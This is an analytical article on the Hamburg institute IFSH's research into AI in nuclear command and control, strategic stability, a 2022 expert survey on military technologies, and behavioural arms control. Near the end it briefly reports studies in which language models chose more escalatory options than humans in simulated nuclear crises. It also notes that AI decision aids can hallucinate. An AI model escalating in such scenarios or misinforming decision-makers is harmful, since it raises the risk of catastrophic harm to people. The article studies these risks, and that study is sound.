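# IFSH research on AI, nuclear command and control and strategic stability

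## IFSH and the question of AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) is a German research institute that studies, among other subjects, how new military technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect the risk of nuclear war. The concern in the nuclear field is that software in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems may come to shape what a government believes about an incoming attack and how long it has to respond. Most of IFSH's nuclear work is not about AI, but the institute has approached the subject through a 2022 survey of experts on twelve military technologies, through proposals for behavioural arms control (agreed limits on what states do with weapons rather than how many they own), and through the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American experts that it coordinates.

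IFSH dates from 1971 and opened a Berlin office in 2019. According to IFSH's *Who we are*, its researchers also study radicalisation, the effects of climate change on conflict, and the future of European security. Most of its work on nuclear weapons falls under one research area, Arms Control and Emerging Technologies, which the political scientist Ulrich Kühn heads. The recent publications in IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* cover subjects as varied as cruise missiles, deepfakes, Huawei equipment in European networks, toxin weapons and public opinion on autonomous weapons. Few of them address AI and nuclear weapons together. One that does is a June 2026 policy brief on AI, space and nuclear risk as fields for cooperation between Europe and China.

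The research area contains a project with the same name, which Kühn also leads. The project combines social science, natural science and "transfer", which means communicating results to politicians and the public.

### Who pays for the work

The German Federal Foreign Office has funded the project since 2019. After the first four years, the ministry granted it a further €4.2 million for another four, according to IFSH's *Major success for Hamburg's arms control research*. The same ministry funds the Deep Cuts Project, to which the commission belongs.

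IFSH as a whole receives more funding from the city of Hamburg than from the Foreign Office. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 2025 grants of about €3.15 million from Hamburg, €1.76 million from the Foreign Office and €0.16 million from the federal research ministry. The Foreign Office thus supplies around 35 per cent of these public grants, and presumably a much larger share of IFSH's spending on nuclear questions.

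None of this gives the ministry a formal say over results. IFSH is a foundation in its own right, and its charter, the *Satzung* (2024), commits it to free research and to publishing its findings. The charter also binds the institute's management to the conditions that funders attach to their money. Hamburg's science authority chairs the board of trustees, which approves the budget and the research plan; the Foreign Office has no reserved seat. IFSH does have informal ties to the ministry. Kühn worked there earlier in his career, and IFSH's *Governance and Structure* lists as a trustee Niels Annen, who took part in the project's launch in 2019 as a minister of state in the Foreign Office.

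The funding plausibly does affect the choice of question. IFSH's flyer *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* describes the project's goal as finding out how Germany could make cooperative approaches to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament more effective. A team with that assignment is unlikely to conclude that arms control for AI is not worth the trouble, so its value is something of a premise in the team's work. The researchers do seem free to criticize German policy bluntly. Kühn's recent titles include "The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence" and, with co-authors, "The Growing Costs of German Status Quo Policies". IFSH's *The Deep Cuts Project introduces its new young commission* describes Deep Cuts as independent and nongovernmental, and acknowledges the ministry's support in the next sentence. That description is fair to the members,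 who do not speak for their governments, but the project depends financially on one of those governments.

### Kühn's range

Before joining IFSH, Kühn worked for the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and the Foreign Office. The research profile in IFSH's *Dr. Ulrich Kühn* lists nuclear weapons policies, conventional deterrence and arms control, NATO and European security, the war in Ukraine, and the security policies of China, Russia and the United States, but not AI.

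Kühn's publications support this. IFSH lists 41 journal entries for him from 2015 to 2026, including translations. No title mentions AI, and one mentions emerging technologies. The rest are about the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American nuclear weapons in Germany, whether Europe should have its own deterrent, and similar topics. Counting titles is a crude method, and the list omits research reports, including the 2022 survey he co-wrote. AI is still a small part of his work even counting that survey, the journal issues he has edited on technology and stability, and an article on behavioural arms control.

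His recent work has mostly been about the autumn of 2022, when Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In 2025 he published an article on why Russia did not use them, and in 2026 he and Philipp Fischer published a timeline of the crisis. The crisis is also a central topic of his associateship at Harvard, which began in autumn 2025, according to IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. In *Perceptions in the Euro-Atlantic*, a policy brief for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, he attributes the rising risk of nuclear use mainly to renewed competition between the United States and Russia. On this view, technology affects the risk, but its main source is political.

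### Where AI could enter the chain

NC3 consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. It helps to picture a chain: sensors pick up a signal, officers assess it, a leader decides, an order goes out, a weapon flies. Real systems are messier. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and a great many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. (John Shanahan is a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre.)

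Machine learning could detect a missile plume in satellite data faster than a person can, or track the mobile launchers and submarines that now survive by hiding. But developers have to train such systems on missile tests, space launches and simulations, because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection Boulanin (2019) edited for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency makes the more general point that many military problems offer little data and are hard to simulate. Machine-learning systems can also fail badly on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data, and an adversary can supply such inputs on purpose. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but real attack data to train on are still lacking.

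Officers who assess a warning must compare it with data from other sensors and with intelligence about the other side's actions. Software could sort and summarise this information for them, but this risks automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Shanahan expects this bias to be strongest under time pressure and stress. He is more troubled that a model may be used well upstream, in a conventional intelligence system. The people judging the warning may then not know that AI shaped it, and the model's errors may spread through other systems before reaching them. An adversary could also try to deceive the officers and leaders directly, for instance with a deepfake recording of a head of state.

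A leader may have only minutes to decide if the state plans to launch on warning, that is, to fire before the incoming missiles land. AI could lengthen or shorten that time. Soviet and American planners turned to automation in the 1960s to give their leaders longer, as John Borrie recounts in Boulanin's collection. In the same collection, the political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts that AI could do this, but he sees the larger danger outside NC3. If AI speeds up conventional war, a state that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive may adopt launch on warning, or even strike first. Faster processing also does not necessarily give the leader more time to decide. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, under human authority.

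The remaining stages are the order and the weapon. Software could in principle reroute messages around damaged links or, at the extreme, issue the order itself. Petr Topychkanov, another of Boulanin's contributors, reports that Russia decided in 2011 to reactivate the automated command system that the Soviet Union had built for retaliation, and that it was exploring autonomous vehicles that might carry nuclear weapons. The Soviet system uses an older kind of automation than machine learning, but the hazard is much the same, because by this stage there may be nobody in a position to reject a false warning or a forged command.

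It is hard for outsiders to establish how much AI these systems now contain. In September 2025, Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very poor. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle the system's designers had not allowed for, had triggered the alarm. The sensing link had failed, yet the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

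The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to assess the warning. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. He reported a malfunction, so the Soviet leadership never had to decide whether to launch. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and a launch would also have depended on other people and sensors, so nobody can say how close war was.

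An AI system that checked the satellites against the radars might have rejected the alarm before Petrov saw it. But the engineers had not foreseen the reflection that caused it, so the training data would probably have lacked it too, and a classifier could have made the same mistake with the same confidence. An adversary who understood the flaw might even have reproduced it.

The human side seems more worrying. Petrov doubted a machine with a poor reputation, but an officer whose system has been right for ten years has much less reason to doubt it, and less still if it has already merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment or if the procedure leaves him two minutes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. That is plausible for tools that people use daily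 and whose mistakes they can notice, but officers on nuclear watch get almost no such practice, since real attacks do not occur and serious false alarms are rare.

### Strategic stability and the quarrel over its meaning

A false alarm is more dangerous between some states than between others. Specialists discuss this difference in terms of strategic stability, which a nuclear relationship has when it has both crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Arms race stability is the absence of incentives for either side to increase the number or quality of its nuclear forces.

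James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, traces this reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013). If one side can destroy the other's weapons on the ground, each side may fear losing its own weapons if it waits, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Acton treats the two parts as the same fear acting over different lengths of time. Within minutes or days, it may push a state to fire or to put its forces on alert. Over months it may lead a state to move weapons it already has, and over years to build new ones. In early 1962, Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

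AI matters to both parts because it might help locate nuclear weapons that states now hide. If an adversary could reliably track submarines and mobile launchers, their owner would have reason to use them early in a crisis and to build more of them in peacetime. Acton counts perceived incentives as well as real ones, so the owner only has to believe that its forces can be tracked. Jean-Marc Rickli warns in Boulanin's collection that a state may act on a mistaken belief about an opponent's AI, which is hard for outsiders to judge because it is software. Confidence in nuclear forces also affects how states use AI. According to Horowitz's 2026 article, the more a state trusts its second-strike forces, those that could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. This implies that dangerous uses are most likely in states with the most vulnerable arsenals.

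Kühn (2023) considers the concept of strategic stability fuzzy to begin with. In *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century*, his introduction to a special issue of the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*, he also names four pressures on it: the growing number of nuclear rivalries, new technologies, the crisis of arms control, and a wider acceptance of "softer" norms. The first is a fundamental problem because Schelling's logic assumes two players, and a missile that China builds with the United States in mind will alarm India too. AI is one of several new technologies. According to IFSH's summary of the introduction, only one of the issue's four articles deals specifically with AI.

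Governments also disagree about what strategic stability means. Acton found that American officials mostly used the narrow sense, while Russian officials extended the term to missile defence and the balance of conventional forces. Many Chinese writers doubted that it fitted a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. Some Western critics would drop the concept, arguing that wars start for political reasons and not because of how missiles are based. Acton accepts that premise but replies that once a crisis has begun, for whatever reason, it is still better that nobody feels forced to shoot first. That seems right, but it also means the concept does not explain why crises begin.

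Researchers who study AI also disagree about what strategic stability means. In the special issue's article on AI, *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) define it broadly as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. Boulanin uses the term to mean that states are confident no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. Suppose that cheap autonomous drones made a border war between two nuclear powers more tempting but threatened neither side's missiles. The drones would harm strategic stability under Nadibaidze and Miotto's definition but not under Boulanin's.

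## A survey of thirty experts on twelve military technologies

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) surveyed 30 experts on how twelve military technologies would affect crisis stability, arms race stability and humanitarian principles up to 2040. It defined stability narrowly, as the first two of these measures, and considered only US relations with Russia and China. By humanitarian principles it meant the legal and moral rules that limit harm to civilians and soldiers in war. The experts expected mostly harm, but they were more hopeful about AI that gathers and processes military information. This result has the most direct bearing on NC3 because that category includes early warning.

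### Thirty experts and 54 questions

The experts all came from Western Europe and North America. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and paid them. About three-quarters had worked on the subject for at least ten years. They filled in the questionnaire between September and November 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then discussed the preliminary results in small groups.

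The questionnaire adapts a procedure from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for rating new technologies by maturity and impact. It had 54 questions on each technology, 15 of them about maturity. The experts rated how ready the technology was in the United States, Russia and China in 2021, and how ready they expected it to be in 2030 and 2040. The scale runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation), and a technology rated 7 or higher counts as deployable. The experts also listed what was driving or delaying the technology in each country.

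The other 39 questions dealt with impact. The experts answered each with a score from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") and could add a comment. Most of these questions form pairs, because a technology can help in one use and do harm in another. For example, the experts rated the extent to which a technology could improve NC3 and the extent to which it could degrade it. In the crisis section, one pair covers lengthening and shortening the time for decisions, and two more concern the quality of information and situational awareness. Seven questions have no counterpart, including one on whether the technology could help deliver a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them.

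An expert who answered every question would have given 576 scores. Few can have done so, because the researchers sought only people who could judge at least five of the twelve technologies and encouraged them to skip any they did not feel confident judging. The experts gave about 8,000 scores in total, less than half of what 30 full questionnaires would have produced, so about 14 experts judged each technology on average.

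### Mostly harm, with one favourable result for AI

The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, and half of them by 2030. The table shows whether the scores leaned, on balance, towards strengthening or weakening. C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the information side of military operations. Directed energy weapons use lasers, microwaves or particle beams. Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

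| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| AI for weapons and effects | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Quantum for hardening and exploiting systems | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
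| Quantum for C4ISR | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Anti-satellite capabilities | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Hypersonic weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Directed energy weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Physical human enhancement | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Cognitive human enhancement | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

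Six technologies weaken all three measures, and three of those six are uses of AI. The experts thought that AI-guided drone swarms and long-range munitions could support a disarming first strike, hit NC3 sites or kill a country's leaders. They expected AI in cyber operations to multiply the effect of a physical attack, and also to cause accidents, since operators may not understand what an automated process has set off. On information warfare, they thought it is easier to deceive leaders than to break into NC3. A faked video of a president ordering a nuclear strike would have to get past several checks. But a steady stream of false information could divide a government's security staff over what to believe, while an alarmed public presses for quick action.

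Some experts also saw benefits in these technologies. AI weapons might help American allies deter a larger attacker, and AI could find and close weaknesses in NC3 software before an enemy exploited them. But when the experts explained how a technology could degrade NC3, much of what they described was hardware, such as anti-satellite weapons that destroy warning and communications satellites, lasers that blind sensors, and hypersonic missiles that reach command centres deep inside a country. One expert implied that directed energy weapons could threaten Russia's ability to launch on warning, and that Russia might respond by relying more on automation in its NC3.

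The experts who favoured AI for C4ISR argued that it would give commanders a clearer view of events, help allied forces work together, and help leaders draw up and send orders early in a crisis. That clearer view makes a government less likely to escalate by mistake. AI might also improve monitoring of arms control treaties. But experts also warned of automation bias, hostile tampering with data, and shorter decision times that push leaders to use their weapons before they lose them. One expert thought that states with such good intelligence about their rivals might see less need for arms control.

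AI for C4ISR scored favourably by only a narrow margin. Its strengthening and weakening scores were the most evenly matched of all twelve technologies, and Favaro and colleagues call it the most "neutral", although their summary also lists it as one of the two with the most positive effects. The table records only which score was higher, not by how much. For example, it lists synthetic biology as strengthening crisis stability, although the experts did not expect it to affect crises significantly.

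### What goes into a stability score

The wording of the questions probably helped AI for C4ISR. Of the four pairs on crisis stability, one concerns the quality of information and another situational awareness. The authors say they designed the questions to be statistically independent, so that nothing would count twice. But a technology that improves the information available in a crisis would almost certainly improve situational awareness too, which gives software designed to process information an advantage. The question about a disarming first strike is closest to the authors' own definition of crisis stability, but it has no positive counterpart, and they do not explain how they included such questions in the balance.

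The arms race score has a similar problem. The paired questions cover regional stability, existing treaties, non-proliferation and verification, but not whether a rival would want more warheads. This may explain why AI for C4ISR scored well even though the experts also wrote that Russian and Chinese efforts to catch up with the United States were likely to intensify competition.

Favaro and colleagues noticed another distortion themselves. Many of the effects the experts considered positive made the United States or its allies stronger than their rivals, while the prospect of those rivals catching up led to negative scores. The researchers think this probably happened because the panel was all Western, and want later studies to include Russian and Chinese experts. A Russian panel would presumably have thought harder about what American C4ISR can detect in Russia. Zatsepina (2026), who examines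 the Russian case, argues that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, and that this could increase the risk of misperception as AI enters their decision-making.

### Sorting the technologies into clusters

To find out which technologies have similar effects, the authors used k-means clustering, a standard machine-learning method for sorting items into groups. Each technology becomes a point, with its scores as coordinates. With 48 scores per technology, the points lie in a space of 48 dimensions, and technologies that the experts scored alike lie close together. The procedure has five steps:

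1. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k.
2. The computer places k provisional centres at random.
3. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, measuring straight-line distance.
4. It moves each centre to the average position of the points in its group.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the centres stop moving.

The aim is to find groups $C_1,\dots,C_k$ with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ that make this sum as small as possible:

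$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

The procedure can miss the best answer. For example, four imaginary technologies might have the paired scores A (4, 1), B (5, 2), C (1, 4) and D (2, 5). The best grouping puts A with B and C with D, giving a sum of 2. But if the two centres start at A and B, C joins A and D joins B, because those centres are slightly nearer. The centres then move to (2.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 3.5), no point changes group, and the procedure stops with a sum of 18. Analysts usually avoid this by running the procedure from many random starts and keeping the best result, which common software does automatically.

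Favaro and colleagues grouped the technologies into five clusters. The most worrying cluster contains AI for information warfare, anti-satellite capabilities, directed energy weapons and hypersonic weapons, and has a high negative effect on crisis stability. The other three uses of AI form a cluster whose effect on arms race stability ranges from low to high, because it combines C4ISR with weapons and cyber operations. The two quantum technologies form another cluster, the two kinds of human enhancement form a fourth, and synthetic biology is on its own. They found it striking that the technologies in the most harmful cluster have so little in common technically, and used this finding to argue for controlling several technologies together.

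The finding depends on a single technology, AI for information warfare. Before the survey, the researchers had divided the twelve technologies into four families: AI, quantum, biotechnology with human enhancement, and "projectiles, propulsions, and platforms" (anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed energy weapons). The algorithm kept those three weapon types together and the two quantum technologies together, but split synthetic biology from human enhancement. It moved only AI for information warfare into a different family.

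An earlier study, which Favaro led at King's College London with much the same method, also produced different groups. She summarised it in an article that the European Leadership Network (2021) republished. The study covered ten technologies and only crisis stability. Deepfakes shared a cluster with satellite jamming, hypersonic missiles shared one with anti-satellite weapons, and directed energy weapons had their own. The technologies that IFSH later put into one cluster were spread over three. Since the lists and the questions differed, neither result refutes the other, but the clusters evidently depend a good deal on what the researchers ask.

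### Testing the numbers

With 48 scores for only twelve technologies, the distances between points tend to become similar, so it means little to call two technologies "near" each other. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. To address this, Favaro and colleagues measured and plotted the distances between all 66 pairs of technologies. The plot had two peaks, so some pairs were clearly close and others clearly far apart. That is decent evidence of some structure in the data, though it would fit two or three groups as well as five.

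The authors also calculated a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its group, and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The average for the five groups was below 0.5, which the authors read as "reasonably compact and separate", noting that no universal threshold exists. Many analysts would call such a score weak. The Calinski-Harabasz score, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, looks better at just over 12. By the standard formula, the five groups then account for about 87 per cent of the variation among the technologies, although dividing twelve points into five groups would account for a good part of it in almost any data.

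It is less clear which scores went into the analysis. Of the 48 scores, 39 measure impact and nine are readiness levels. If all 48 went in, as the authors' discussion of dimensions implies, some technologies may share a cluster partly because they are equally mature. The authors also replaced missing values before the analysis but do not say how. The method could matter quite a lot if they filled in scores for experts who had skipped a technology, but it hardly matters if they worked from the average of the answers they had.

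Oddly, for almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about its maturity in 2021 than about its maturity in 2030 or 2040, and for AI in cyber operations their scores for both later dates were identical. The authors suspect anchoring. Because they had named 2040 as the end date, the experts may have assumed that everything would be ready by then. The scale probably also contributed, because a mature technology cannot score above 9.

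In general, the authors defend the survey as a record of what experts think, biases included, in a field with very little public data. They ask readers to treat the results as perceptions, not objective reality. This is reasonable, but the research they cite found that past forecasts of military technology were fairly accurate for physical hardware and less so for information technology, and that experts have predicted the progress of AI no better than laypeople.

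### Does better information calm a crisis?

The favourable result for AI in C4ISR has some support. In the King's College study, AI for intelligence and surveillance fell into a cluster that Favaro named "illuminate" and saw as an opportunity to strengthen crisis stability. The two studies share a lead author and a method, so their agreement is weak confirmation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for AI in early warning: greater accuracy would mean fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks, making a surprise first strike less likely to succeed. Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, makes a related argument that satellite images allow people outside government to check nuclear threats. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that certain new weapons technologies could also strengthen defences and make states less afraid of one another,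 especially alongside arms control that limits the quality of weapons.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. They look at AI outside nuclear weapon systems, starting with software that supports military decisions by describing a situation, predicting what will happen next or recommending a response. They argue that humans would still make the decisions, but under conditions that make good judgement harder. Even a purely descriptive system, in their view, can push a commander towards escalation by the way it presents information. Prediction works well where physics governs the outcome, such as where a missile will land, but badly for an adversary's intentions, which are what leaders in a crisis most need to know.

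They also examine counterforce, the ability to strike an enemy's military forces, including nuclear ones. AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines and guides conventional weapons to them may tempt the state that owns them to fire early, and may embolden the state with the better sensors. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the large arsenals of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The IFSH survey covered none of these three countries.

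Much of this disagreement depends on who gets better information, and about what. The favourable comments in the survey mostly describe a government that better understands what is happening to it. Chernavskikh and Palayer also consider a government that learns where its enemy's missiles are. The same satellites and software can supply both kinds of knowledge. A state that can track its rival's launchers has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but gives its rival more reason to fear one. Public satellite images are less of a problem because both sides can see them. The survey result is therefore most convincing for systems that only watch for an incoming attack, and much less so for intelligence that also helps with targeting.

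SIPRI's authors also think that errors in decision-support software are most dangerous where forces can launch within minutes, as in the United States and Russia. China normally stores its warheads apart from its launchers, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that faster military AI will leave less time for decisions, though it says delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational.

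Even accurate information can do harm if it makes leaders overconfident. Favaro, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, returned to emerging technologies and nuclear escalation in *False Sense of Supremacy* (Favaro and Williams, 2023), an article on the war in Ukraine for the special issue that Kühn introduced. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) uses "false sense of supremacy" to mean states' belief that their advanced capabilities let them control escalation, a belief that tends to make them more aggressive. No scored question in the 2021 survey dealt with this kind of overconfidence.

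The war in Ukraine has also partly tested the argument from clarity. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (Herzog 2024) draws on examples ranging from hypersonic missiles to cheap drones and open-source intelligence, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. This conventional war gives little reason to expect that more data will remove uncertainty, although leaders in a nuclear crisis would have less time and perhaps better sensors.

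### The forecasts in 2026

Five years after the survey, the maturity forecasts look sound, and some look cautious. The experts expected hypersonic weapons to advance rapidly by 2030, and Russia was already claiming to have used them in Ukraine before the report appeared. In 2021 the experts considered AI for cyber operations nearly mature, and commercial AI models can now find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

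Several experts doubted that AI weapons would perform as well as their advocates hoped. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has since used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. These attacks hit nuclear forces and part of an NC3 system, much as the experts had feared, but the survey left out attackers without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine. Russia did not answer with a nuclear strike, but its 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

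The forecast for C4ISR is harder to check because the technology has changed. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar, the experts named high error rates, a lack of representative training data and poor judgement as the main technical obstacles. Military software can now answer questions in ordinary language, and Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that this ease of use may lead operators to overestimate what the software can do. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) add that AI decision aids may fail by producing false statements ("hallucinating"), although they too think that some new technologies could contribute to stability.

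Researchers can now also observe how such systems behave. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did in fictional scenarios of nuclear escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time, made decisions in simulated nuclear crises. The experts who scored AI for C4ISR did so in 2021, before either study existed.

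## Proposals for controlling AI in nuclear decisions

Arms control between Washington and Moscow has mostly limited things that each side can count, such as missiles, bombers and launchers. Software is hard to limit this way because a state can copy a program in seconds and alter it soon after inspectors leave. IFSH researchers largely assume this in their proposals and focus on how states use AI and the weapons around it.

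### Why counting and inspection fail

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but with AI the two are unusually hard to tell apart. A program that finds wildfires in satellite images works much like one that finds missile plumes, and the same company may sell both. Banning the method would damage the civilian economy, while banning only its military use would require looking inside a given system to establish what it is for.

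No nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its warning system closely enough to find out whether it can recommend a launch. The inspectors would need to see the system's code, its training data and its links to other systems, and the more they learned, the more easily their government could deceive or disable it. Counting the warheads on a missile is less risky because inspectors can do it while the warheads are covered, without learning how they are built.

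Some AI hardware is easier to count, because developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that outsiders can find. But a program that classifies radar signals needs far less computing power, so a limit on chips would barely affect early warning.

In *Non-Proliferation and Emerging Technologies*, an interview about IFSH's newly expanded research in the field, Kühn (2019) rejected the belief among policymakers that it was too late to regulate new dual-use technologies. His later proposals are much less like traditional regulation.

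### Limits on behaviour

In 2024 Kühn and Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, proposed behavioural arms control between the United States and China. They argued that classical nuclear arms control was dead because most agreements with Russia had lapsed or stopped working, China refused to limit its growing arsenal, and Congress was too divided to be relied on for new treaties. They also doubted that this kind of regulation suited AI.

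Instead, they want governments to use informal declarations, which need no treaty or inspectors, to restrain the actions most likely to cause escalation. Their model is the parallel announcements American and Soviet leaders made at the end of the Cold War to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. The declarations would also cover non-nuclear technologies and be open to countries other than the great powers.

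The proposal is mainly about China, and AI is a small part of it. Kühn and Williams also want the two countries to notify each other of missile launches, discuss their nuclear doctrines and consider limits on producing material for warheads. On AI, they ask both governments to keep the handing of nuclear command decisions to software without human oversight from becoming accepted behaviour. They also want to discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites. These two measures might reduce AI risk as much as the measure on AI itself, since warning software is only as reliable as the data it receives.

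These proposals require some agreement on which behaviour is dangerous. Kühn and Williams assume that most military and political leaders would find certain acts destabilising because they invite misperception. They concede that somebody has to define "responsible" behaviour, and that recent attempts have come mostly from the United States and its allies. China, for example, has shown little interest in an arrangement like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 to keep encounters between their warships from escalating. It objects to the American patrols themselves, and rules that make patrols safer also make them easier to continue.

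Kühn and Williams returned to the subject in 2025, when they edited an issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that grew out of two 2023 workshops in Washington and Hamburg. IFSH's *Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies* summarises the finding that whether governance works depends on the actors involved, the timing of regulation and the nature of the technology. The articles cover policies from multilateral regulation to unilateral deterrence, so they treat arms control as one instrument among several.

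That conclusion is sensible, but so general that it would fit almost any outcome. Regulation looks especially hard to time for military AI, because governments do not yet know which uses are dangerous, but if they wait to find out, their armed forces will already depend on the software.

### Several technologies at once

Favaro and colleagues proposed controlling several technologies together, citing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent.

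The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted a task, defending a country against long-range missiles, so it covered interceptors, launchers and radars. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to discuss limits on future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. A modern equivalent might forbid states to disable each other's nuclear command systems by any means, including malware, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and forged messages, so negotiators would not have to define AI.

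The treaty is a more useful precedent for drafting such a rule than for enforcing one. Compliance would be much harder to check. Large radars take years to build and are visible from space, and in 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty, as Moscow eventually admitted. Satellites cannot detect malware hidden in a command network. The treaty's broad wording also did not prevent disputes. From 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based lasers, and in 2002 the United States withdrew.

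### Accidents and misjudgements

Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder address AI much more directly in a chapter of *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control*, edited by Hegewisch (2026) for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats. The volume is the policy brief on Europe and China among IFSH's recent publications. The chapter began as a paper for a Sino-German conference in November 2025.

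Fella and Bumeder distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental if nuclear weapons are used without the leader's decision, or against it. It is inadvertent if the leader decides to use them based on false information, or in a war that neither side meant to become nuclear.

They think governments should find it easy to agree on preventing accidents, because leaders work hard to gain control of their armed forces and do not want to give the decision to use nuclear weapons to a general or a machine. But a leader who keeps control may still prefer not to say so. Nuclear threats work partly because adversaries fear that a war could get out of hand. Keeping quiet about AI adds to that fear, which benefits a state that expects to lose a conventional war. In their view, this helps explain why China, the United States, France and Britain have promised to keep a "human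 in the loop", while Russia, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have not.

Pakistan and Israel do not fit this pattern neatly. Pakistan is conventionally weaker than India, yet it endorsed the Blueprint for Action of an international process on responsible military AI. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) treat this as a notable exception to Pakistan's habit of discussing military AI without reference to nuclear weapons. Israel is conventionally stronger than its neighbours, and its silence is easier to explain by its refusal to discuss its nuclear arsenal.

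Inadvertent escalation worries Fella and Bumeder more, and it can happen without any AI inside NC3. Suppose that during a conventional war, software condenses large amounts of sensor data into a list of targets, and an officer has seconds to confirm each one. One of the targets is a missile launcher that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The enemy takes its destruction for the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces, so it disperses its remaining launchers and fits warheads to missiles. To the side that fired first, this looks like preparation for a nuclear attack. Germany, Poland and Japan therefore matter too, because they are acquiring weapons that could hit such targets.

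The chapter recommends that targeting software warn its users when a target may have a nuclear role. This seems useful, but the software would need data on where the enemy's nuclear forces are, and the same data can be used to attack them. A less risky recommendation is to keep detecting missiles by two physically different methods, heat and radar, so that one faulty sensor is not enough to confirm an attack.

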